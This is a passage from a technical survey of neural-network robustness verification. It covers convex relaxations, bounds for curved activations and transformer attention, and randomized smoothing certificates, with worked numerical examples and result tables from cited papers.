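*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time, by bounding each neuron's output in terms of all its inputs instead of their weighted sum. In the two-neuron network, x₁ is at most 0.5, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 0.5 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 0.5 − x₂. The two outputs therefore sum to at most 1, and the margin is at least 0.25, which is its exact minimum. A neuron may need exponentially many of these inequalities, so the verifier has to search for the useful ones. Other methods relax several neurons jointly or use semidefinite programming, which Wang and colleagues found to be about a thousand times slower than β-CROWN.

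### Functions that are hard to build from ReLUs

Training can make a network's relaxation tight, as interval training does, but this restricts what the network can compute. For example, the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 can be written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its true maximum is 1, but intervals give an upper bound of 2 and the triangle relaxation gives 1.5. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no ReLU network can compute functions of this kind with exact bounds under the triangle relaxation.

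Interval bounds are even weaker. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows that for any network classifying only three points, there is a valid requirement on those points that intervals cannot prove. Both results concern bounds computed without case splitting.

ReLU has a different drawback for Lipschitz certificates, which work best when every layer has an l_2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The function |x| never changes faster than x, so its constant is 1. Written as the ReLU network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), however, it has two linear layers with constant √2 each, and their product is 2. Scaling each layer's constant down to 1 reduces the output to |x|/2.

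Adding layers does not solve the problem. When a ReLU is off, small changes in its input do not change its output. A network with slope 1 or −1 everywhere cannot lose any change in its input this way, so its last layer must give zero weight to every ReLU that is off for any input. The remaining ReLUs are always on, and the same argument then applies to the layer before. The whole network must therefore be linear, so it cannot represent |x|. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) proves a general version of this result.

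Their answer is GroupSort, an activation that sorts its inputs in small groups. Sorting only rearranges values, so a small change in the input keeps its size. To compute |x|, the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, GroupSort puts the larger one first, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. Every layer has Lipschitz constant 1, and the result is exactly |x|. The Lipschitz networks of Lai and colleagues sort pairs in this way. Exact verifiers still apply to them in principle, because sorting a pair (a, b) needs only one ReLU. The larger value is b + ReLU(a − b) and the smaller is a − ReLU(a − b).

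### Replacing some ReLUs with linear functions

One way to make certification easier is to reduce the number of undecided ReLUs. Linearity grafting, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces selected ReLUs with linear functions γz + ω, where γ and ω are learned during training. A linear function needs neither relaxation nor splitting. However, grafting changes the network, so the certificate applies only to the grafted network, not the original.

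Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, start from an adversarially trained network, replace ReLUs that are often undecided, have a wide range of preactivations and feed into large weights, and then continue adversarial training. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at an l_∞ radius of 2/255. The certified shares are for the first 1,000 test images and come from the α,β-CROWN verifier, with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

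| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Certified before | Certified after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B | 80.1% | 73.2% | 36.7% | 51.6% |
| ConvBig | 86.8% | 74.3% | 1.5% | 46.2% |
| ConvHuge (17 million parameters) | 89.6% | 79.6% | 0.2% | 32.3% |

On CNN-B, the share of undecided neurons fell from 16.7 to 5.1 percent and the mean verification time from 134 to 29 seconds. Adding a training term that pushes the remaining ReLUs towards always on or always off, and removing small weights, raised ConvHuge's certified share to 51.4 percent but lowered its accuracy to 68.9 percent. On MNIST, with each method's own extra training term, the new selection rule certified 81.8 percent, compared with 95.3 percent for the 2022 rule.

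Han and Kim attribute the gains to a smaller local Lipschitz constant, which fell from about 66 to 17 in their measurements on CNN-B. Grafting does not always reduce this constant. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which has slope 1, but replacing the first ReLU with a linear function of slope 1 gives x − ReLU(−x), which has slope 2 for negative x. The measured fall must therefore be partly due to which neurons they chose and to the training that followed.

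Training directly for certification still gives stronger results on CNN-B. Grafting with the extra term reached 71.1 percent accuracy and certified 52.0 percent, while a network trained with the *CTBENCH* library reached 71.0 percent accuracy and certified 58.3 percent. The *CTBENCH* network took 184 minutes to train, compared with 39 minutes for grafting without the extra term.

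## Sigmoid, GELU, softmax and transformers

Exact verification by cases relies on activations made of straight pieces, but many networks use curved ones. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises in an S shape from 0 to 1, and tanh does the same from −1 to 1. Language models such as GPT and BERT use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. These models are transformers, which also multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input. A verifier can enclose each of these operations in simpler bounds, but the bounds are always somewhat loose.

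### Splitting a curve

Splitting a sigmoid's input range produces shorter curves rather than the straight lines that result from splitting a ReLU at zero. Between z = 0 and z = 2, the straight line joining the ends of the sigmoid lies up to 0.041 below the curve. The largest gap falls to 0.012 with two equal pieces and to about 0.003 with four. Each halving divides the gap by roughly four but never removes it.

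A verifier that keeps splitting can still certify most robust predictions, given enough time. If the true minimum margin is 0.01, the accumulated error eventually falls below 0.01 and the lower bound becomes positive. If the minimum is negative, a fine enough search finds an input that changes the prediction. But if the minimum is exactly zero, the lower bound may stay just below zero forever, and the search may never reach an input where the margin is zero. The verifier cannot detect this case, so a method that must always stop needs a tolerance. For example, it might leave minimum margins between −0.001 and 0.001 undecided.

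No one knows whether any algorithm could do without the tolerance. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects this question to a problem that the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski asked for an algorithm that decides whether any given statement about real numbers is true, where the statements are built from addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Such an algorithm exists for statements without the exponential.

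The theorem covers networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a rarer activation called NLReLU, which is ln(1 + ReLU(z)). An algorithm that answers every verification question about these networks exists if and only if Tarski's algorithm exists. One direction is straightforward, because exponentials can express all four activations, so Tarski's algorithm would also verify the networks. For the other direction, Isac and colleagues construct the logarithm from the activations. For x between 0 and 1,

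σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

Logarithms then give products, since ln a + ln b = ln c means that c = ab, and further steps recover the exponential.

This second direction needs NLReLU, as Isac and colleagues acknowledge. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh, the theorem therefore shows only that a solution to Tarski's problem would make them verifiable, not that verifying them is as hard as Tarski's problem. The paper's introduction nevertheless states the result for smooth activations in general. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still lists Tarski's problem as unsolved.

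*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reports a result by Wurm on some other activations, including arctan, the Gaussian e^(−z²) and ELU, which is z for positive inputs and e^z − 1 for negative ones. Verifying such networks exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem that most researchers believe is harder than the NP-complete ones.

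The difference from ReLU largely disappears when some error is allowed. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that finding a network's largest output to within a given error is NP-complete for any activation with a finite Lipschitz constant, including sigmoid and ReLU.

### Lines around an S-shaped curve

Linear bound propagation needs one line below each activation function and one above it. The sigmoid bends upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z. When the range of z is entirely positive, the chord between the two ends lies below the curve and every tangent lies above it. When the range is entirely negative, the chord lies above the curve and every tangent lies below it.

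If the range contains zero, CROWN combines the two kinds of line. The upper line passes through the left end of the curve and is tangent to it at some point d > 0. The lower line passes through the right end and is tangent to the curve at a negative point.

Take the range from −2 to 2, where σ(−2) = 0.1192 and σ(2) = 0.8808. The point of contact d must satisfy

σ(d) − σ(−2) = σ′(d)·(d + 2),

because the line from the left end has to arrive with the slope of the curve. A numerical search gives d ≈ 0.917 and a slope of about 0.2041. By symmetry, the lower line has the same slope, so

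0.4727 + 0.2041z ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.5273 + 0.2041z,

up to rounding. The lines are 0.055 apart, while an interval bound allows any output between 0.119 and 0.881. If the range were −2 to 0.5, the point of contact 0.917 would lie outside it, and the chord would become the upper line.

### GELU and shifted lines

GELU multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most z. This use of the Gaussian is unrelated to noise. As z increases, GELU falls from nearly 0 to about −0.170 at z = −0.75, then rises. A verifier therefore cannot bound it by evaluating only the ends of a range. On the range from −2 to 0, for example, the end values are −0.046 and 0, but the curve dips to −0.170 in between, so a certificate based on the end values could be false. GELU also has two inflection points, at −√2 and √2, so a rule for choosing tangents has to distinguish more cases than for the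 sigmoid.

Designing such rules by hand for each activation is slow. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with SLiR, a method that works for any slope m. The line mz + b lies above an activation f on the range from l to u if b is the largest value of f(z) − mz on that range. Setting b to the smallest value gives a line below f.

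For the sigmoid, σ(z) − mz can only reach its largest value at an end of the range or where the curve has slope m, and a formula gives the points with that slope. With m = 0.2 on the range from −2 to 2, these points are z = ±0.962. Among them and the two ends of the range, σ(z) − 0.2z is largest at z = 0.962, where it equals 0.531, so the upper line is 0.531 + 0.2z.

GELU has no such formula. SLiR instead encloses the curve once between two piecewise linear functions:

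1. It approximates the curve with straight segments.
2. It samples the curve along each segment and uses a Lipschitz constant to limit how far the curve can rise or fall between samples.
3. It shifts each segment up by enough to stay above the curve, and shifts a copy down by enough to stay below.

After that, finding the offset for any slope only requires comparing the segments' end values. This makes it practical to adjust all the slopes in a network by gradient descent to make the output bound as tight as possible. Every slope gives a valid line, so the search cannot produce a false certificate, apart from rounding errors.

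Kern and colleagues tested convolutional networks with six unusual or recent activations, on 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table shows four of the MNIST networks at an l_∞ radius of 8/255. The first column of numbers gives the number of images on which an attack found no adversarial example, so no sound verifier could certify more. α-CROWN is the version of CROWN that optimizes slopes, and the "other" column gives the best result from three other methods for general activations.

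| Activation | Attack limit | α-CROWN | Best other | SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 70 | 73 | 75 |
| Swish, z·σ(z) | 86 | 47 | 76 | 76 |
| Mish, z·tanh(ln(1 + e^z)) | 92 | 6 | 28 | 66 |
| LiSHT, z·tanh(z) | 95 | 9 | 11 | 86 |

SLiR's gains are large only where earlier bounds were poor. On fully connected networks with six layers of 500 neurons, it certified 33 images with sigmoid and 21 with tanh, compared with 33 and 20 for α-CROWN. On the GELU network for CIFAR-10, at radius 1/255, it certified 21 of 100 images, while attacks put the upper limit at 60. It was also slower than α-CROWN in most of the MNIST tests, taking about 58 seconds per image for GELU compared with 35. Its main advantage may be convenience, since the activations that both tools support took 154 lines of code in SLiR and 1,340 in α-CROWN.

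### Branch and bound for curved activations

Splitting can tighten these lines, but this helps less for a curve than for a ReLU. Splitting the sigmoid at zero on the range from −2 to 2 removes only about a quarter of the area between the lines. A verifier therefore has to choose the splitting point carefully, and it may have to split the same neuron several times.

GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, introduced as an extension of α,β-CROWN, handles these choices as follows:

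1. Before verification, it goes through many possible ranges for each type of activation. For each range, it finds the splitting point that leaves the smallest total area between the lines on the two sides, and stores the point in a table.
2. If ordinary linear bounds fail to certify an image, it estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the margin. To save time, it reuses linear bounds from the first attempt instead of propagating new ones through the whole network.
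3. It splits the most promising neuron at the point in the table, and computes new bounds for both cases with the same kind of multipliers as β-CROWN.
4. It splits every undecided case again in the same way, until none remain or time runs out.

The same procedure covers operations with two inputs, such as a product, because splitting either input tightens the bounds on the result.

Shi and colleagues trained most of their test networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and verified them at an l_∞ radius of 1/255, with 300 seconds per image. They excluded images that plain CROWN could certify or that an attack could cause the network to misclassify, so the table counts only difficult cases. "4×100" means four layers of 100 neurons. An LSTM is a network that reads its input step by step and multiplies sigmoid and tanh values together.

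| Network | Images | Certified without splitting | Certified by GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4×100 | 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Tanh, 4×100 | 100 | 25 | 49 |
| Sine, 4×100 | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| GELU, 4×100 | 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU, 4×500 | 100 | 27 | 39 |
| LSTM, 64 hidden neurons | 100 | 9 | 14 |

The gains shrink as the networks grow, and they were smaller on older MNIST networks, where the images were not selected this way. Splitting raised the number of certified images from 62 to 71 out of 100 on a sigmoid network with six layers of 100 neurons, but the number stayed at 62 on one with nine layers. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were too loose for splitting to fix, possibly because these networks had no robust training.

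The comparison with other tools also revealed a probable soundness error in an extension of the verifier Marabou. The extension had certified 96 images on the nine-layer network, but an attack succeeded on all but 92 of the images tested, so at least four of the certificates appear to be false.

### Attention, softmax and layer normalization

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers standing for a word, part of a word or patch of an image. In an attention head, linear functions turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by a constant. Softmax converts a token's scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that add up to 1:

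aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)).

The head then outputs the average of the values with these weights.

In an ordinary layer, fixed weights multiply varying inputs, so linear bounds pass through unchanged. In attention, both factors of a product can vary. Suppose a query entry q and a key entry k each lie between −1 and 1. Multiplying out (q + 1)(k + 1) ≥ 0 and (1 − q)(1 − k) ≥ 0 gives two lower bounds:

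qk ≥ −q − k − 1 and qk ≥ q + k − 1.

The first bound is exact at q = k = −1 but gives −3 at q = k = 1, where the product is 1. The second is exact at q = k = 1 and loose at q = k = −1. CROWN-BaF, a verifier that Zhouxing Shi and others published in 2020, always uses the first.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines the two bounds. The larger of L₁ and L₂ equals L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁). Replacing this ReLU with its lower line of slope α gives (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂, which is linear and valid for every α between 0 and 1. In the example, α = 0.5 gives the constant −1. The paper's tool, BuFFeT, chooses α for every product by gradient descent. It performed about the same as CROWN-BaF on one-layer transformers, but certified radii up to 3.6 times as large on six-layer ones.

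Bounding each product separately still ignores any inputs that the two factors share. If q and k both equal the input x, their product is x², which is never negative, but every bound of the form above equals −1 at x = 0. DeepT, a transformer verifier from 2021, tracks shared inputs with zonotopes, which describe each number as a centre plus multiples of common symbols that range from −1 to 1. Multiplying two such expressions produces products of symbols, so DeepT must add new symbols to enclose them.

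Softmax also links its outputs, since raising one weight lowers the others. Suppose a token has three scores, each between 0 and ln 2, so that each exponential lies between 1 and 2, and the corresponding values are 0, 1 and 2. Each weight can be as low as 0.2, so a verifier that bounds the weights separately computes a lower bound of 0.2·1 + 0.2·2 = 0.6 on the weighted average. This bound is too low because the weights must add up to 1.

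Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) prove in *Vertex-Softmax* that the minimum always occurs when the tokens with the smallest values have their highest scores and all others have their lowest. Only the cut-off between the two groups is unknown, so n tokens leave n + 1 candidates. In the example, the candidates give averages of 1, 0.75, 0.8 and 1, so the exact minimum is 0.75. On small attention networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, this bound raised the share of correctly classified images that were certified from 20.3 to 77.8 percent at an l_∞ radius of 0.03. With all ten digits and a radius of 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3 to 12.9 percent.

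Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute the difficulty of verifying transformers to softmax, while Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, argues that it comes from the product of query and key. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can compute the exact worst case of an attention head in polynomial time, even with softmax. If the query also varies and the tokens range over boxes, the problem is NP-hard even for two tokens. Softmax alone has an l_2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/2, and *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses this bound to construct attention networks with known robustness.

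Ataei's account fits the *Vertex-Softmax* results better. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that their bound is the tightest possible given only an interval for each score. Any remaining looseness at this step must therefore come from ignoring how the scores are related to each other or to the values.

Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, subtracts the mean from a token's entries and divides by √(variance + a small constant). The division can magnify tiny changes. For a token with two entries, a and −a, and a constant of 0.00001, changing a from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the first normalized entry from −0.95 to 0.95. A verifier has to bound the square root and the quotient over the whole range of variances, and the bounds become loose when the variance may be close to zero. The standard transformers that Liu and colleagues certified avoid this problem because their normalization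 leaves out the variance.

### The size of certified transformers

Recent certificates cover small transformers or parts of larger ones. The table lists several, with the input change that each allows.

| Source | Model | Allowed change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | image transformers, 1 or 2 layers | l_∞, 1/255 | 49 to 72 difficult images per network |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | attention block for Fashion-MNIST | l_∞, 0.02 | 14.0% of images |
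| Liu and colleagues | text encoders, up to 6 layers | one word, in l_1 | radii up to 3.6 times CROWN-BaF's |
| Liu and colleagues | TinyBERT, 4 layers | one word, in l_1 | radii up to about 2.7 times CROWN-BaF's |
| Ataei | single heads of GPT-2 small | normalized tokens | bounds typically 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN's |

In the first row, which covers a transformer with two layers and six heads, GenBaB certified 56 of the 69 images on which an attack had failed, while α,β-CROWN without splitting certified 7 and DeepT certified 1. Most of this gain came from splitting the transformer's ReLUs. When Shi and colleagues split only the ReLUs, they still certified 55 images. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much splitting would help a transformer with GELU.

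Liu and colleagues' radii measure distances between word embeddings. A certificate covers changes to only one word of the sentence, and it covers a synonym only if the synonym's embedding lies within the ball.

The largest encoder of Liu and colleagues has six layers with a hidden size of 512, or about 9 million weights excluding word embeddings. TinyBERT has 4 to 5 million, counted the same way. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has about 124 million parameters in total, but Ataei certifies its attention heads one at a time, not the model's answer. Deployed language models have billions of parameters, and one with 10 billion is about a thousand times larger than the six-layer encoder. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) calls formal verification intractable at this scale and estimates robustness from samples instead. *Evaluating and Improving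 the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that current formal methods apply only to small networks, though it expects that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

LipNeXt has two billion parameters and an l_2 certificate, so size alone does not prevent certification. However, LipNeXt is not a transformer. The score in ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because its slope with respect to the query is the key itself. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) can certify a variant of the image transformer because the variant replaces attention, the operation that makes transformers hard to verify, with shifts of features between neighbouring positions.

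*BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier for large language models that checks every possible output whose probability exceeds a chosen tolerance. This can bound how likely a harmful answer is, but it does not show that the answer stays the same when someone rewords the question.

### Replacing a smooth network with a ReLU network

A tempting shortcut is to replace each curved activation with a few ReLUs and verify the resulting network exactly. For example,

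h(z) = ReLU(0.2z + 0.5) − ReLU(0.2z − 0.5)

rises in a straight line from 0 at z = −2.5 to 1 at z = 2.5 and is constant elsewhere. It differs from the sigmoid by at most 0.076, at the two corners.

A certificate for the ReLU network does not by itself certify the original network. Let g be the original margin and g̃ the approximate one, and suppose |g(x) − g̃(x)| ≤ η for every x in the input set. Then proving g̃ > η throughout the set also proves g > 0 there. Testing the two networks on sample images cannot establish the bound η, because they might agree on every sample but differ at an untested input in the set where the original network's prediction changes.

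The required η can be large. If the margin is a weighted sum of 100 sigmoids with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, replacing each sigmoid with h gives η = 100 × 0.1 × 0.076 = 0.76. In deeper networks, errors from earlier layers also carry forward. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so if the absolute weights entering each neuron add up to 10, each layer can multiply the previous layer's error by 2.5 and add up to 0.076 of its own. The error bound is 0.076 after one layer, 0.27 after two and 0.74 after three. After four layers it is useless because it exceeds 1, the full range of a sigmoid.

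With n well-chosen straight pieces per activation, η falls roughly in proportion to 1/n², but the exact verifier must distinguish more pieces at every neuron as n grows. For products, the verifier must also first bound both factors, because no function with finitely many straight pieces stays within a fixed distance of qk for all q and k.

SLiR places one piecewise linear function below the activation curve and one above it, so no separate error calculation is needed. A proof that allows each activation to take any value between the two functions covers the original curve, including errors passed on from earlier layers. Kern and colleagues use the functions only to compute lines, but an exact solver could also use them directly by giving each activation a variable that must lie between them. Any certificate would then hold for the smooth network, although the gap between the functions could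 still prevent the solver from certifying predictions with very small margins.

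## Randomized smoothing and its Gaussian noise

Nearly all the methods so far depend on how a network computes its answer, so they need new bounds for a curved activation or an attention layer. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's answers. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input, takes a majority vote and certifies the outcome of that vote. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls the method "black-box" because it applies to any classifier without modification.

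### The procedure

Most later work builds on the version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). It adds independent Gaussian noise to each pixel value, always with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ. The original network is called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the class, A, that the base classifier is most likely to give for a noisy copy of the input. The probability that the base classifier gives A for a noisy copy is p_A.

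Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure bounds it from samples:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies, and take the most frequent answer as a guess for class A.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies, and count how often it answers A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9 percent confidence.
4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, certify class A for every change with an l_2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p_A), using the lower bound in place of p_A. Otherwise, abstain.

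Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. The second step needs new copies because a class selected from the first batch partly by luck would have an inflated count in that batch.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the base classifier labels 99,100 of the 100,000 copies as A. The lower bound on p_A is then about 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33, the certified l_2 radius is about 1.16. Dividing this by √d, where d is the number of input values, gives an l_∞ radius. That radius is about 5/255 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and below 1/255 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values.

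This formula assigns all the remaining probability to a single rival class. With a separate upper bound p_B on the runner-up's probability, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). If p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, this gives 0.77σ instead of 0.25σ. Yang, Duan and colleagues observe in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) that implementations usually set p_B = 1 − p_A anyway.

### Deriving the radius

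When an attacker changes the input by v, the noisy copies centre on x₀ + v instead of x₀. The certification procedure uses how often the base classifier returns A around x₀, but has no information about which copies get a different label. The certificate must therefore hold even for the arrangement of labels that leaves A with the fewest votes after the shift.

To find this arrangement, compare how likely each noisy copy is before and after the attack. For the copy x₀ + z, the density after the attack divided by the density before it is

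exp((2v·z − ‖v‖₂²)/(2σ²)).

Only the term v·z depends on the copy, so the ratio is highest for copies that lie far out in the direction of v. Before the attack, the copies with answers other than A have a total probability of at most 1 − p_A. In the worst case, the copies with the highest ratios get these other answers, up to that limit. The worst base classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to v, with answer A on the near side. The same argument underlies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart.

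Only the noise along v now matters, and this is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x₀. The attack moves the centre of the noise towards it by ‖v‖₂, and A's share of the votes falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖v‖₂/σ).

A's share stays above one half as long as ‖v‖₂ is less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a change of length 0.5 can reduce A's share from 99 to 91 percent, and one of length 1 can reduce it to 63 percent.

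The result doesn't depend on the direction of v because Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction. This symmetry makes Gaussian noise fit the l_2 norm, which also doesn't depend on direction. No other noise with independent pixels has this symmetry.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that this radius is the largest that can be certified from p_A alone. For any change to the input longer than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), there is a base classifier with the same p_A whose smoothed version predicts a different class. If the base classifier is linear, the certified radius equals the distance from the input to its decision boundary.

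Earlier proofs for Gaussian noise gave smaller radii. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) traces them back to a 2019 guarantee by Lecuyer and others, which used differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a published result. Salman and others later rederived the radius by showing that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share has l_2 Lipschitz constant 1/σ. Smoothing thus gives any network a known Lipschitz constant, whereas the networks of Lai and colleagues need specially built layers to get one.

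The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, but p_A is high only if the classifier usually predicts the same class despite the noise. On an ImageNet image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an l_2 norm of about 194, which is 167 times the certified radius of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the effect of such training when smoothing with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. At an l_1 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a network trained without noise reached a certified accuracy of 12.8 percent, barely better than guessing, while one trained with noise reached 60.4 percent.

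### Noise for other input sets

Uniform noise suits the l_1 norm. Suppose the noise on each pixel is uniform between −λ and λ, so that the noisy copies fill a cube. An attack shifts the cube by v, and the part of the old cube that the new one no longer covers is at most a share ‖v‖₁/(2λ) of its volume. Class A cannot lose more votes than this, so it still wins if

‖v‖₁ < 2λ(p_A − ½).

The table compares three kinds of noise, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel. Laplace noise with scale b has the same radius formula as the exponential blur in TSS. For Gaussian noise, the l_1 radius equals the l_2 radius.

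| Noise | l_1 radius | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2λ(p_A − ½) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian | σΦ⁻¹(p_A) | 0.13 | 1.16 |
| Laplace | b·ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))) | 0.08 | 1.38 |

Laplace noise gives the largest certified radius when the vote is nearly unanimous, and uniform noise does when the vote is close. In tests by Yang and colleagues, uniform noise had higher certified accuracy at every radius they reported. On ImageNet, it certified 49 percent of images at radius 1 and 25 percent at radius 4, compared with 40 and 14 percent for Laplace noise.

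The wrong noise can greatly reduce the radius that smoothing certifies. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that uniform noise with standard deviation σ cannot certify an l_2 radius above 2√3·σ/√d. For σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this limit is 0.031, while Gaussian noise certifies 1.16 when p_A = 0.99.

Adding noise does not help against l_0 attacks, which can change a few pixels by any amount, because a large enough change outweighs the noise. Levine and Feizi proposed random ablation, which hides pixels instead. Suppose each copy of a 784-pixel image shows only 40 randomly chosen pixels. If an attacker changes 8 pixels, at most 8 × 40/784, or 41 percent, of the copies contain a changed pixel. The other copies are unchanged, so any class that had more than 91 percent of the votes keeps a majority.

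The noise can also differ between pixels. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, use Gaussian noise with a separate standard deviation σᵢ for each input value. Dividing every input value by its σᵢ turns this back into ordinary Gaussian smoothing, so the certificate covers an ellipsoid:

√(v₁²/σ₁² + … + v_d²/σ_d²) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With two pixels, σ₁ = 0.25, σ₂ = 1 and p_A = 0.99, the ellipse extends 0.58 in the first direction and 2.33 in the second. It has the same area as the disc of radius 1.16 that equal noise of 0.5 gives. The ellipse helps when the network can tolerate more noise in some pixels than in others, because the distance to the nearest decision boundary limits an l_2 ball's radius in every direction.

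ANCER sets the standard deviations separately for each test image to maximize the volume of the certified region. A larger volume does not always mean better protection. The ellipse above excludes a change of 1 in the first pixel, which the disc includes. Eiras and colleagues therefore call one certificate superior to another only if its region contains the other's.

Choosing the noise for each image also violates the theorem's assumption that the noise is the same at the original and the attacked input, because ANCER would choose new noise for the attacked one. To keep its certificates valid, ANCER stores earlier inputs with their certified regions and makes later predictions agree with them. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence on the data is a major drawback.

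Smoothing can randomize other things as well, such as the amount of blur in TSS or the movement of brightness for Wasserstein distance.

### A general recipe

Researchers first worked out each pairing of noise and norm separately. Yang and colleagues give a procedure for many pairings at once, which they call the differential method:

1. Choose a noise distribution and a norm.
2. Among all regions that contain a share p of the noisy copies, find the one whose share grows fastest when the input starts to move, with distance measured in the chosen norm. Call this growth rate s(p).
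3. The other classes start with a share of at most 1 − p_A and need one half to win. Raising their share from p by a small amount dp takes a movement of at least dp/s(p). Adding up these movements gives the certified radius:

R = ∫ dp/s(p), from p = 1 − p_A to p = ½.

For uniform noise and the l_1 norm, the growth rate is at most 1/(2λ), and the integral is again 2λ(p_A − ½). For Gaussian noise and the l_2 norm, s(p) is the standard Gaussian density at Φ⁻¹(p), divided by σ, and the integral is σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

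This method always yields a valid radius, but not always the largest one. The second method, called the level set method, computes the exact Neyman–Pearson answer by dividing the noise distribution into surfaces of equal density. It works only when these surfaces are very symmetric, such as spheres or cubes, and it produces a table of radii instead of a formula. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the two methods give almost identical results.

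Yang and colleagues also ask which noise is best for a given norm. If the noise is uniform over some shape, then when the input moves a short distance, the share of copies that change is proportional to the area of the shape's shadow in the direction of movement. The best shape therefore keeps its largest shadow small over all the movements that the norm allows. This shape is a cube for l_1, where the extreme movements change one pixel at a time, and a ball for l_2.

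These optimal shapes are called Wulff crystals, after a physicist who studied crystal growth. For l_∞, the shape is a rhombus in two dimensions and a twelve-sided solid in three. In thousands of dimensions it is too complicated to sample from easily, but a ball comes close to it. The optimality theorem covers only inputs where class A barely wins, so it does not contradict the better result for Laplace noise at p_A = 0.99. For l_2, several other spherically symmetric noise distributions performed about as well as the Gaussian, but none did better.

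### The barrier for l_∞

Three papers from 2020 show that no choice of noise makes this kind of certificate work well for l_p norms with p above 2. Their premises differ:

- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution. They require the certificate of radius ε to hold for every base classifier and every input at which the winner's vote share exceeds the runner-up's by more than γ. At least 99 percent of the pixels then need noise with a variance of at least a constant times ε²·d^(1−2/p)·(1 − γ)/γ².
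- Kumar and colleagues assume that the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels, symmetric around zero and continuous, with variance σ². The certificate may use only the two highest vote shares, p_A ≥ ½ and p_B. Its radius is then at most σ/(2√2·d^(1/2−1/p)) times (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).
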